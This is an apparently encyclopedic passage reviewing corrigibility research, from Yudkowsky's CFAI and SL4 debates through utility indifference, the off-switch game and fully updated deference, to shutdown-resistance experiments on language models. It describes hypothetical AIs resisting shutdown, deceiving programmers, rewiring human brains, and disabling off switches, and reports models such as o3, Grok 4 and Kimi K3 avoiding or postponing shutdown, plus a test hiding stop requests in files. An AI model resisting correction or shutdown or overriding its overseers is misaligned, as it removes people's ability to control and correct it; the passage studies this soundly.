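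Yudkowsky applied this to all of an AI's concepts. A seed AI that can change the entry for "sky" in its memory from "blue" to "green" needs to understand that this will not change the colour of the sky. He argued that a thought is already about its object, in reply to the objection that a mind trying to follow a thought to its object only produces another thought. He said a mind needs extra imagery only to think about the thought itself, and then it needs a way to distinguish thinking about the thought from thinking about its object.

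People and AIs can also learn this lesson from experience. A person who tries to cool a hot stove by thinking gets burned. An AI could in principle falsify its own pain reports, but one that had merely confused its thoughts with reality wouldn't see any need to. It would expect a cool stove, touch it, and find that its prediction was wrong. But an AI with a mistaken idea of Friendliness can do the wrong thing while all its predictions about the physical world come true, and it will find out only if somebody tells it.

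The choice of representation also lay behind an exchange on SL4 in December 2002. Bill Hibbard had proposed using human happiness to reinforce an AI's behaviour. Yudkowsky answered that such a system "flash-freezes itself" as soon as it can modify itself. He argued that the system would remove its reinforcement machinery because the machinery exists to change its goals, and any change is a loss when judged by its current goals. He suggested that this seems wrong to people because they treat moral arguments as probable statements about something outside themselves.

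Hibbard suspected that Yudkowsky was picturing a crude learner, while Hibbard meant one that simulates the world to work out which earlier actions produced a later reward. Yudkowsky replied that he had already assumed a simulation and didn't see how it changed anything. He was right, since a better forecast only makes the coming loss clearer. But his argument requires a system that judges the future by its current goals. A learner that judges the future by the reward it expects to receive would keep the machinery and try to gain control of it, much like the AI that aims at whatever G0025 contains.

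### What the missing 10 per cent is worth

Once the description is uncertain, the AI has to allow for two ways of going wrong. Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the current description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. The plan then has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$$

This doubt makes no difference to most decisions because it applies equally to the plans being compared. If a rival plan has a 60 per cent chance of meeting the description, the same discount lowers it to 54 per cent, and the plans' ranking doesn't change.

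The uncertainty no longer cancels out when one of the plans would cut the AI off from further information about Friendliness, for instance by disconnecting the programmers' keyboard. The AI would then be stuck with its present description, which has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If it could find out the right description, and still had a 90 per cent chance of meeting it, its overall chance of success would rise from 81 per cent to 90. The AI therefore has a motive to keep the keyboard connected and to keep asking questions.

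Yudkowsky gives two ways an AI could value the missing 10 per cent without knowing what is in it. An AI capable of abstract reasoning can conclude that asking the programmers works whatever Friendliness turns out to be. A less intelligent AI can use the more cumbersome method of going through the possibilities one at a time. If Friendliness is X, asking raises the AI's chance of choosing X from 50 to 90 per cent, and if Friendliness is Y, asking raises its chance of choosing Y by the same amount.

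He wanted the AI to value correction only because its description of the supergoal might be wrong. In his view, a separate instruction to let the programmers alter the supergoals would become a goal above the others, as certain and as easy to misread as any other fixed goal. He also warned against taking the single figure of 90 per cent literally, because a real AI would hold many conclusions about Friendliness, some better confirmed than others, and would know of large areas where it had none.

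His example is a data-mining program, less intelligent than a human, that tries to be efficient in order to fulfil users' requests, and fulfils requests in order to be Friendly. It is 98 per cent confident that fulfilling a request is Friendly. A user can press a "happy user" button, and the programmers can type that the program has been unFriendly. If both happen for the same request, the program has found an exception. After enough exceptions, it can look for a common feature and try out a rule, such as one against fulfilling requests from Saddam Hussein.

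### "Love thy mommy and daddy"

Yudkowsky introduced the mechanism with four short comic dialogues. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer, and the programmer protests that he didn't mean that. Yudkowsky gives the AI a different design in each dialogue, which changes how it responds to the protest.

An AI with fixed supergoals ignores the correction, because revising its goals would make a universe full of copies less likely. It doesn't dispute that he meant something else by "love", but nothing in its goals makes his meaning relevant.

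Next, the programmers patch the AI by putting a further goal above its supergoals, and the AI infers that its real aim is to maximise the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system. It gives up on the copies and proposes to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction, then to convert galaxies into satisfied brains. He objects that what matters is the things he is satisfied *with*. The AI agrees that he is dissatisfied now but points out that he soon won't be. The patch has only moved the certainty up a level, because the AI now treats his satisfaction as the goal instead of as a sign that its goals are right.

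In the next version, the AI has causal validity semantics, which lets it treat its goals as an attempt to carry out what a sane programmer would want. After it has already transformed the Midwest, it reasons that if the programmer has changed his mind, he has probably learned something, and it agrees to revise its goals.

In the last dialogue, Yudkowsky gives the AI better-integrated external reference semantics, some injunctions and several rounds of "wisdom tournaments", exercises in which an AI considers how it would have handled a problem if its design had been poorer. The AI still thinks it should probably turn the universe into copies of the programmer. But it remembers having been wrong about its goals before, and it knows that a ten-second delay would do much less harm than obliterating the Midwest by mistake. It asks, is told "Jeepers, no!", and strengthens the habits that led it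 to ask.

This AI understands love no better than the others did. It behaves better because it doubts its interpretation and because the programmer has already discussed this kind of case with it, including how little harm a delay would do. Yudkowsky wrote that probabilistic supergoals would be unsafe without the rest of the structure.

### What "Friendliness" refers to

An AI can do the arithmetic in the 81 per cent example without aiming at anything outside itself. Yudkowsky describes a system that has only probabilistic supergoals. Each supergoal has a number that carries over to its subgoals, events sometimes change the numbers, and the system can imagine futures in which they have changed. The same description fits a system with several goals of different strengths that events raise or lower. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one," he warns. Unless the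 designers are very careful, the supergoals will be proxies for the signals that adjust them, and the AI will pursue the signals.

Suppose an AI gives 70 per cent to one account of Friendliness and 30 per cent to another, and a keystroke can reverse the figures. If the figures are goal strengths, the AI may guard the keyboard, because reversing them would work against its present goals. Or, if it cares about its score under whatever figures are in force, it may press whichever key makes a high score easiest. If the figures are probabilities, it gains nothing by pressing the key, because its own keystroke is no evidence about Friendliness. The figures are probabilities because of how the AI models the causes of keystrokes.

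CFAI pictures the programmers as outside objects who know about Friendliness and whose knowledge causes what they type. The programmers supply this picture by typing it in, so it shares the circularity of their other affirmations. It also leaves open what their knowledge is about. An AI could treat their statements as evidence about what is really good for people, what the programmers believe is good, or what they will type next. These are all facts outside the AI, and it could be uncertain about any of them. The same statements fit all three readings as long as the programmers are right and nobody interferes with them. The readings diverge when the programmers are mistaken or the AI can influence them, which are exactly the cases the mechanism was meant to handle.

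Yudkowsky kept returning to the danger of pursuing the signal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he described an AI with a "reward button" that people press when the AI pleases them, which might fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, surveyed proposed remedies in a paper accepted in 2013. He concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for rational self-improving systems above a certain capacity, although many people thought such systems would choose not to wirehead.

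CFAI includes a test of whether an AI would look beyond the signal its programmers give it. Yudkowsky imagines a traffic-control AI with a supergoal called "Travelness". Its programmers never give it a general rule, but tell it that getting vehicle 4,383 to its destination at 40 miles per hour is Travelly, then say the same of vehicle 4,384, and so on through thousands of vehicles. Vehicle 4,145 arrives just after a falling refrigerator has hit all the programmers, and the question is whether the AI has any opinion about what to do with it.

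A person who sees a grid of 10,000 letters, all C except for one D, looks for what caused the D or assumes it is an error. Yudkowsky describes several ways the AI could come to a similar expectation.

- It could predict what the programmers would have said, and assume that what would be Travelly tomorrow is Travelly today.
- It could look for the simplest pattern in what they have already said.
- It could work out, perhaps from a brain scan, that a general belief about vehicles lay behind their separate statements.

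Even a faint expectation would affect what the AI does. If the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Travelness is stable over time, and a 10 per cent chance that the programmers would have said 40, it has a 1 per cent reason to move the vehicle, and it does so because it has no reason not to. If the programmers say, with 0.001 per cent confidence, that the vehicle should travel at 39, the AI will still think 40 more likely.

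An AI could have no expectations about Travelness only if it believed that Travelness changes the instant a programmer's lips move, and that nothing earlier, including the programmer's thoughts, affects it. Yudkowsky thought an AI was very unlikely to end up with such an odd belief unless its programmers arranged it. If he was right, an AI will usually treat its supergoal as having a pattern of its own, and it can disagree with a particular statement by a programmer. But it finds that pattern in what the programmers say, so it will also learn any consistent prejudice they have, and will learn it better the more consistent they are. Yudkowsky accepted that external reference semantics doesn't tell an AI where Friendliness comes from. An AI with nothing else would have to take the programmers' account of this on trust, and it might give that account only a 10 per cent chance of being true.

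In November 1999, before he designed the goal architecture, Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list against the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who held that what our words refer to depends partly on our own scheme of description. Yudkowsky called his own view "Externalism" and argued that reality existed before people did, and that people evolved to model it. He conceded that nobody can prove that a thought refers to anything, since such a proof would mean that our thoughts define reality. This is a reasonable defence of the existence of an outside world, but it doesn't settle which part of that world a word refers to, and explaining to an AI what "Friendliness" refers to just gives it more words to interpret.

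### Objections and replies on SL4

Some list members approached the same difficulty by considering the AI's mind. Ben Goertzel wrote in March 2002 that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other things in the mind, which leaves little room for something outside the mind to fix that meaning. Two months later, Yudkowsky complained to him of a "horrible double bind" in explaining Friendly AI. He thought he shouldn't explain it through moral arguments, because they work only on an AI that already listens to them. Comparing the task to creating a personal philosophy was more useful, but the AI's builders couldn't rely on that either, because it assumes behaviour they have yet to build in. For example, they would have to make the AI ready to treat moral arguments as being about something outside itself. Hibbard made a related point in 2003 when someone defended the institute's guidelines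 as being about minds that derive their own values. According to his index *SIAI critique*, he replied that values can only be derived from values. This also applies to external reference semantics, since evidence about Friendliness will influence an AI only if the AI already wants whatever Friendliness turns out to be.

In June 2002, a list member called Anand asked how the AI would decide what counts as "normative", meaning what an ideal reasoner would conclude. Yudkowsky answered that it would use its own best model of the facts for factual questions. For moral questions, "normative" might at first mean whatever the programmers said it meant. The AI would then study their judgements to work out what produces them, until even the programmers thought its judgement better than theirs. He worried that an AI might become powerful before it got that far. It might have to proceed with much of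 the target undefined, then use its new intelligence to simulate the education it had missed and work out what it should have been aiming at. He thought the main practical challenge might be to let a very young AI practise filling in unfinished definitions.

Anand wrote back with more questions, and Yudkowsky replied six days after his first answer with an imaginary conversation that he thought should have been in CFAI. In it, a programmer discusses the "mommy and daddy" dialogues with an AI called Aileen. The programmer tells Aileen that programmers' horror usually points to a mistake in the AI's design but doesn't prove there is one. Selfish programmers might build an AI that grows wiser, becomes altruistic and horrifies them by refusing to make them kings of the world, and the AI would be right. Those programmers would change their minds if they became more intelligent, but the programmers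 in the dialogues would still object.

This is the clearest answer on the list to what "Friendliness" refers to, because it separates the target from anything the programmers say or feel. Aileen immediately finds a weakness when she asks what would happen if greater intelligence made every human selfish. The programmer says, very tentatively, that the AI should then look beyond the people who built it and respect all six billion humans equally, and perhaps future beings too. So what people would think if they were more intelligent isn't the final standard either, and the programmer is relying on his present moral judgement to say so.

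Aileen also doubts that a rule about horrified programmers could override the foundations of its own reasoning. The programmer suggests that it should be a little unsure of everything, since the world might have come into existence five minutes ago, with false memories. Aileen answers that this helps slightly, but general uncertainty gives it no particular reason to side with the programmers. It accepts the rule only when the programmer argues that going along with mistaken programmers is probably a recoverable error, while defying correct ones is not. An uncertain supergoal needs further content of this kind before it gives an AI reason to accept anyone's corrections. Yudkowsky still felt "tentatively ready" to call the CFAI design structurally inescapable, because the AI should be able to recognise any fault he could imagine as the work of a fallible programmer.

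Two years later, Yudkowsky gave up the idea of an outside target that the AI tries to satisfy. In June 2004, Michael Roy Ames, another list member, described collective volition, Yudkowsky's new proposal, as data that an AI would use to work out what people want. Yudkowsky objected that an AI that constantly aimed to satisfy human wishes would "wirehead on altering humans" so that their wishes were easy to satisfy. This is the problem of the AI that wanted to rewire its programmer, extended to all of humanity. External reference semantics removes an AI's motive to tamper with its description of the target, but if the AI can also change the target, such as what people happen to want, it can keep an accurate description and change the people. Yudkowsky now wanted the AI to regard its own decision-making as an approximation to what humanity would decide if it knew more and thought better, though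 he wasn't sure how to define this formally.

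## Whether uncertainty makes an AI accept correction

The AI in CFAI had a reason to keep its programmers' keyboard connected, because its description of Friendliness had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. Researchers now call an AI's disposition to accept correction or shutdown "corrigibility". *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a corrigible AI as one that lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage, and it builds new systems only if people can correct those too.

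Yudkowsky was one of the paper's four authors, and MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2014), credits the institute's "Friendly AI research team". The paper's requirement about repairs resembles CFAI's rule that a safeguard should be one the AI would restore if somebody deleted it, but the paper does not cite CFAI, and there is no stated link between the two.

Soares and colleagues considered goal uncertainty as a route to corrigibility and quickly rejected it. They imagined an AI that aims to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies people. Its programmers expect that they can stop it by saying they are dissatisfied. The AI would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but because it has no doubts about its aim, it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

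### Building corrigibility from utility functions

They tried instead to design a suitable utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the AI wants it. They took the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button, and looked for a way to combine a function that represents the AI's normal work, $U_N$, with one that rewards shutting down, $U_S$.

The obvious method is to use $U_N$ until somebody presses the button and $U_S$ afterwards. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the AI will try to prevent the press, perhaps by deceiving its programmers. If the reward is too high, it will have an incentive to get the button pressed, and if it can't reach the button itself, it might deliberately cause harm to frighten people into pressing it.

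Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which balances the two cases with a correction term:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

Here *a* is the AI's first action and *E* is the average it expects. When the button is pressed, the correction gives the AI whatever it would have expected to gain without the press, so the AI neither gains nor loses by changing the chance of a press. The AI also shuts down when the button is pressed. But Soares and colleagues found two faults in their version of the technique.

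The first appears when the AI builds other machines. Suppose it writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site, and making the machinery stop when someone presses the button would take a little extra effort. The correction term compensates the AI for anything it loses under $U_S$, so it won't make that effort, and the machinery keeps running after the AI has shut down.

The second fault is that, before any press, the AI behaves as if the button will never be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it can expect 5. But it could also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the AI values this plan at 10 and builds the arm.

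Soares and colleagues described the problem as "wide-open", and later theorists found that the difficulty was not limited to their equations. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when this means giving up something else they value. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the negative result to a broad class of agents that simply maximise expected reward and see only part of their surroundings.

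### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) returned to the idea that uncertainty could make an AI accept correction. Their coauthor Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, became the best-known advocate of this approach. They noted that earlier work had, at best, made an AI indifferent to its off switch, and they wanted an AI with a positive reason to keep the switch. Their argument closely resembles CFAI's account of the keyboard, though they do not cite it.

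In the game, a robot is considering an action and wants whatever is best for a human, but doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer by telling her its plan and waiting for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth

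$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

The robot therefore defers. It has no reason to disable the switch, because she uses it only when the robot would have harmed her.

If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, she sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) + 0.4 \times (-20)e = 6 - 14e$$

This reaches zero when *e* is about 0.43. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by switching itself off.

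Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the human never errs, deferring to her is never worse than the robot's alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. The proof depends on the robot treating her decision as evidence about what is good for her. If it regarded being switched off as a random event, such as a power cut, it would gain nothing by waiting.

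In the example, the robot expects the action to do harm, so its alternative to deferring is safe. A robot that expects the action to do good is more dangerous, because its alternative is to act without permission. The table keeps the payoffs the same and changes only the robot's confidence.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Human error rate at which it stops deferring |
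|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

When the robot is 99 per cent confident, it gains only 0.2 by asking, and it loses more than that to the person's mistakes if the person errs more than about one time in fifty.

The paper gives a formula for this when the robot's belief about the action's value *U* follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of deferring is

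$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*, and $\pi'$ measures how fast that probability rises with *U*. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and it approaches zero as the robot's uncertainty does. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

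A robot should sometimes ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer him an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't identify useful actions to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off.

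### When the AI has learned enough

An AI that asks good questions becomes less uncertain, so it gradually loses its reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw part of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

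Yudkowsky developed this into a general objection, the *Problem of fully updated deference*. Suppose programmers tell an AI that it should let them shut it down because they know something about its ideal target that it doesn't. If the AI believes them, it can do better by studying them until it has that knowledge too. In the earlier example, deferring to a person who errs one time in ten is worth 4.6. If the AI could work out by observation whether that person would really want the action, disabling the switch and acting on that knowledge would be worth 6.

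The AI can have a reason to resist shutdown even before it has finished learning. If it expects to become better than its programmers at pursuing the target, a shutdown today would prevent that.

Yudkowsky considered whether designers could stop the AI from learning too much. They might make it believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about the target, but then it would have no reason to defer to humans. If it is left with doubt that no observation could settle, the AI will average over the possibilities and act as though it had a fixed goal. For instance, an AI that can't tell whether it should make paperclips or staples might fill half the universe with each, and it would probably rate that outcome above anything people would do.

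The same objection applies to CFAI's keyboard. Once the AI has learned what its description of Friendliness got wrong, or can find out more reliably without its programmers, this particular argument gives it no reason to listen to them.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, 2017) had argued that it can be good for a robot to become less obedient. Its example is a child who accidentally turns on a self-driving car's manual mode. The paper proved that a robot with a correct model of the human does at least as well on average by acting on its best estimate of her preferences as by obeying every order, and does better if she isn't perfectly rational. In the paper's simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only her best orders. On this view, an AI that stops deferring because it has learned what people want is working as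 intended.

A footnote in the off-switch paper gives another reply. A robot that knew exactly what someone wanted might still lack a fact that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. So it has a reason to listen to her even after it has learned her values, at least until it also knows what she knows.

These replies are good if the AI ends up with the right target. Yudkowsky agrees that if designers knew how to specify a starting point from which a superintelligence would reliably learn true human values, they could let it improve itself at any speed. He is concerned about what happens before anybody knows how to do that. An AI that has learned the wrong target and become sure of it has the least reason to let people use the switch, even though that is when they most need it.

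Milli and colleagues accepted that a robot's model of human preferences would almost certainly contain errors. They found that a robot is less obedient than it should be when its model leaves out something people care about, whereas a robot whose model includes irrelevant considerations is more obedient. They therefore recommended using richer models than seem necessary and designing robots to err on the side of obedience for now.

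### Errors the AI does not suspect

An AI can be very uncertain, but about the wrong things. The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. It has good reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but their objections to paperclips don't matter to it.

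Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, had already worked through numerical examples of such cases. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals from her behaviour. In Carey's first case, a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is a fact about the human's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is thus worth either 2 or −50, while a safe action is worth 1.

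There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers got a sign wrong and gave the AI the formula $2 + 52\theta$. An AI with this formula doesn't know $\theta$, but it values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe action, so no order can change its mind. In 5 per cent of cases, the formula is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, so the human loses 50, which lowers her average result by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so she loses on average whatever she says.

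Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty AI ignores that order for the same reason. Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders. She can now order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But if the AI can reach its goal by a route on which the button doesn't work, it takes that route. Carey concludes that designers should aim for a small shutdown module with rigorously verified code, inside a system that has no incentive to remove it even when much else has gone wrong.

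To catch such errors, Milli and colleagues had proposed that the AI follow orders for a trial period while checking whether its model predicted them. If the model predicted badly, the AI would defer permanently. Carey answered with an example of an AI that thinks a better action and a worse one are the same. It predicts every order correctly, passes the test and then always performs the worse action, so it would never shut down if shutting down were the better action.

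Carey accepted that the original theorems hold when the AI's starting assumptions contain no errors, and thought that a system meeting his requirements could probably fit within the same framework. But he objected that a shutdown button is for when other precautions have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the design being right. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) had similarly argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that an AI uncertain about morality would still resist changes to a flawed framework for handling its uncertainty. Yudkowsky had anticipated errors at that level in 2001 and tried to deal with them through CFAI's causal validity semantics.

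### Later theory

Even if an AI has the right assumptions, it may misunderstand what a person tells it. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant considering whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, booking without asking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice's answer. With the second range, a chance of mishearing above about 1.2 per cent would make it better to book without asking.

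Neth also questions whether an AI would always choose to learn. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to agents that are certain they will revise their beliefs correctly. A physical machine has reason to doubt that it will, partly because exact revision can take an impractical amount of computing. An AI designed to give special weight to the worst outcomes might also avoid evidence because the evidence could be misleading.

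Russell's own group found a further limit in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024). In one example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the available code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
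| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So under the best policy the AI sometimes acts without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and she and the AI want the same thing. Giving her more information, or the AI less, can even make the AI defer less often.

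Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about an AI that receives an urgent request to stop. He argues that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anybody has asked it to do anything. His dog would rather eat something foul it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an emphatic request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, and an AI that cares about people should take it seriously. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning and needs the same assumptions. Thorstad says that anyone who expects an AI to ignore such a warning must show that it would be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Carey's faulty AI is an example of such confusion, but one invented case doesn't show how common these errors would be.

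Other researchers have tried approaches that don't rely on uncertainty about goals. Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents, in simple grid-shaped worlds, to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. The agents learned this well and collected coins efficiently within each run. Thorstad objects that when an agent can press a button to lengthen its run, it does so only about half the time, however many more coins it could then reach.

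### Whether current models accept shutdown

An AI that stops when told to might still resist a change to its goals, so experiments on shutdown test only part of what CFAI required. The experiments also use language models, which do not obviously maximise the kind of utility function these theories describe.

Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2 per cent.

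Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions also explained how to comply, and also when the researchers told them that a more capable system would replace them. This suggests that much of the resistance came from conflicting instructions, since the models had a task to finish and nobody had told them that stopping mattered more. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes from the wider set of experiments that resistance is possible, but not that it is common.

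In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a wider range of work. They inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming sessions and gave the models a way to check whether a request came from their trusted operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in real developers' conversations. The table shows the second set, along with two smaller tests in which the models had no way to check a request. For the last column, the researchers hid a request in a file or query result that the model read during its task, and the right response was to keep working.

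| Model | Didn't comply when it could check the request | Didn't comply when it couldn't | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

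The off-switch game assumes that the robot knows who is pressing the switch. If it doesn't, anyone who can get text in front of it can stop a model that obeys every stop request, while a suspicious model may ignore its real operator. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the stop requests it couldn't verify and none of those it could, which suggests that much of its apparent resistance was doubt about the sender.

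Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure to comply. In the developers' conversations, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the request and found it genuine. In some of these, the model may have selected the wrong option by mistake, since in 18.5 per cent of all non-compliant responses in those conversations it agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. In others, the model put the task first. On one programming task, Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it.

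The models complied most readily when told that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the work. Telling a model that it had used 95 per cent of its computing budget and must stop at once sometimes had the opposite effect. Kimi K3 responded to one such order by trying to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

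## Recovering from the programmers' own mistakes

An AI that accepts every correction still depends on somebody noticing that it needs one. If all its programmers share a prejudice or misunderstand what they are building, none of them will correct it. Yudkowsky included two mechanisms in CFAI for such cases. With shaper/anchor semantics, the AI infers the principles behind its programmers' moral statements and uses those principles to correct the statements. With causal validity semantics, it treats its whole design, including the goal architecture, as a fallible attempt to carry out somebody's intentions.

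In June 2002, Yudkowsky told SL4 that people often took CFAI to be about whether AIs would turn on their makers. He had meant to answer the question "How can you make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are?" One reason for asking it was that a seed AI might last forever, or make a choice whose effects do, so a small flaw in a programmer could do permanent damage. The other was that the programmers would be standing in for all of humanity, and if the AI's morality resembled theirs more than other people's, they would have stolen something that belonged to everyone. He concluded that the programmers should follow only a strategy they would be comfortable seeing a different team follow.

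### Shapers and anchors

External reference semantics does not explain how the programmers know about Friendliness. Yudkowsky answers that their knowledge comes from "shapers", his word for anything that helps produce a person's moral conclusions. Some shapers are explicit beliefs, such as the belief that all people are morally equal. Others are habits of thought, such as expecting every decision to have a reason. Shapers can also support or undermine one another. For example, someone who learns that a moral idea spread by appealing to hatred and fear will usually trust it less.

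Yudkowsky gives the example of a woman who proposes that a Friendly AI should give half weight to requests from people whose surnames begin with P. Most people would reject this at once because they see no reason for it. She says that she will be miserable if such people are her equals, and others answer that everyone counts equally. She then says that people with P surnames are responsible for 90 per cent of all mime performances and deserve what they get. This is a bad argument, but it assumes that treating someone differently requires a relevant difference, an assumption Yudkowsky calls "moral symmetry". The argument also makes her conclusion depend on a factual claim that an AI can check.

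Suppose a programmer says that A is moral, and the AI works out that she reached this conclusion from a principle B and a false belief C. The AI can keep B, replace C with the correct belief D, and work out what follows from B and D. It can do this even if she hasn't noticed her mistake and all her colleagues have made the same one. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where the side of the road people drive on is a violent political issue. Both parties want fewer accidents because they value human life, and each believes that its own side of the road is safer. An AI that had learned only one party's conclusion would agree with that party, but if it had also learned the reasoning, it could count the accidents to find out which side is safer.

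Programmers can't always explain their judgements, so CFAI also has "anchors", which are judgements whose causes the AI doesn't fully know and should investigate. A programmer creates one when she says that something seems wrong but she isn't sure she can give all her reasons. To find them, the AI could ask her questions, reason from what it knows about people or, if it were advanced enough, scan her brain harmlessly. With an ordinary affirmation, the programmers know the reason but the AI is too young to follow it.

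Suppose a programmer objects to a plan but gives a fallacious argument. Once the AI refutes the argument, it would normally drop the objection too. If she has marked the objection as an anchor, the AI considers that there may be a sound reason nobody has yet put into words, and looks for it. Yudkowsky warned programmers not to overuse anchors. If a nervous programmer marks every prohibition as an anchor, the AI will trace them all to her nervousness, and evidence that she is worrying needlessly would weaken them all at once.

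Shapers, the causes of the supergoal's content, also change how the AI sees the programmer whose brain it wanted to rewire in the comic dialogues. The AI has no goal of satisfying shapers. If it changes the programmer's brain so that she approves of its plan, it hasn't changed the reasons behind her earlier judgements, so her new approval gives it no information. Yudkowsky still thought an AI might conceivably alter people's moral beliefs to satisfy its supergoal more fully later, if the definition of Friendliness rested partly on the human species. He took some comfort that the AI would at least count the alteration as a harm.

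All of this requires a very capable AI. Yudkowsky thought a young AI's guesses about shapers were more likely to be totally useless than right. He suggested letting it practise making them with very low confidence, so that it could learn from repeated mistakes. He admitted that its knowledge of shapers might still be basically useless when a hard takeoff first became possible. If so, the mechanism for correcting the programmers' shared mistakes would be missing just when those mistakes could become permanent.

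### Why people's principles might converge

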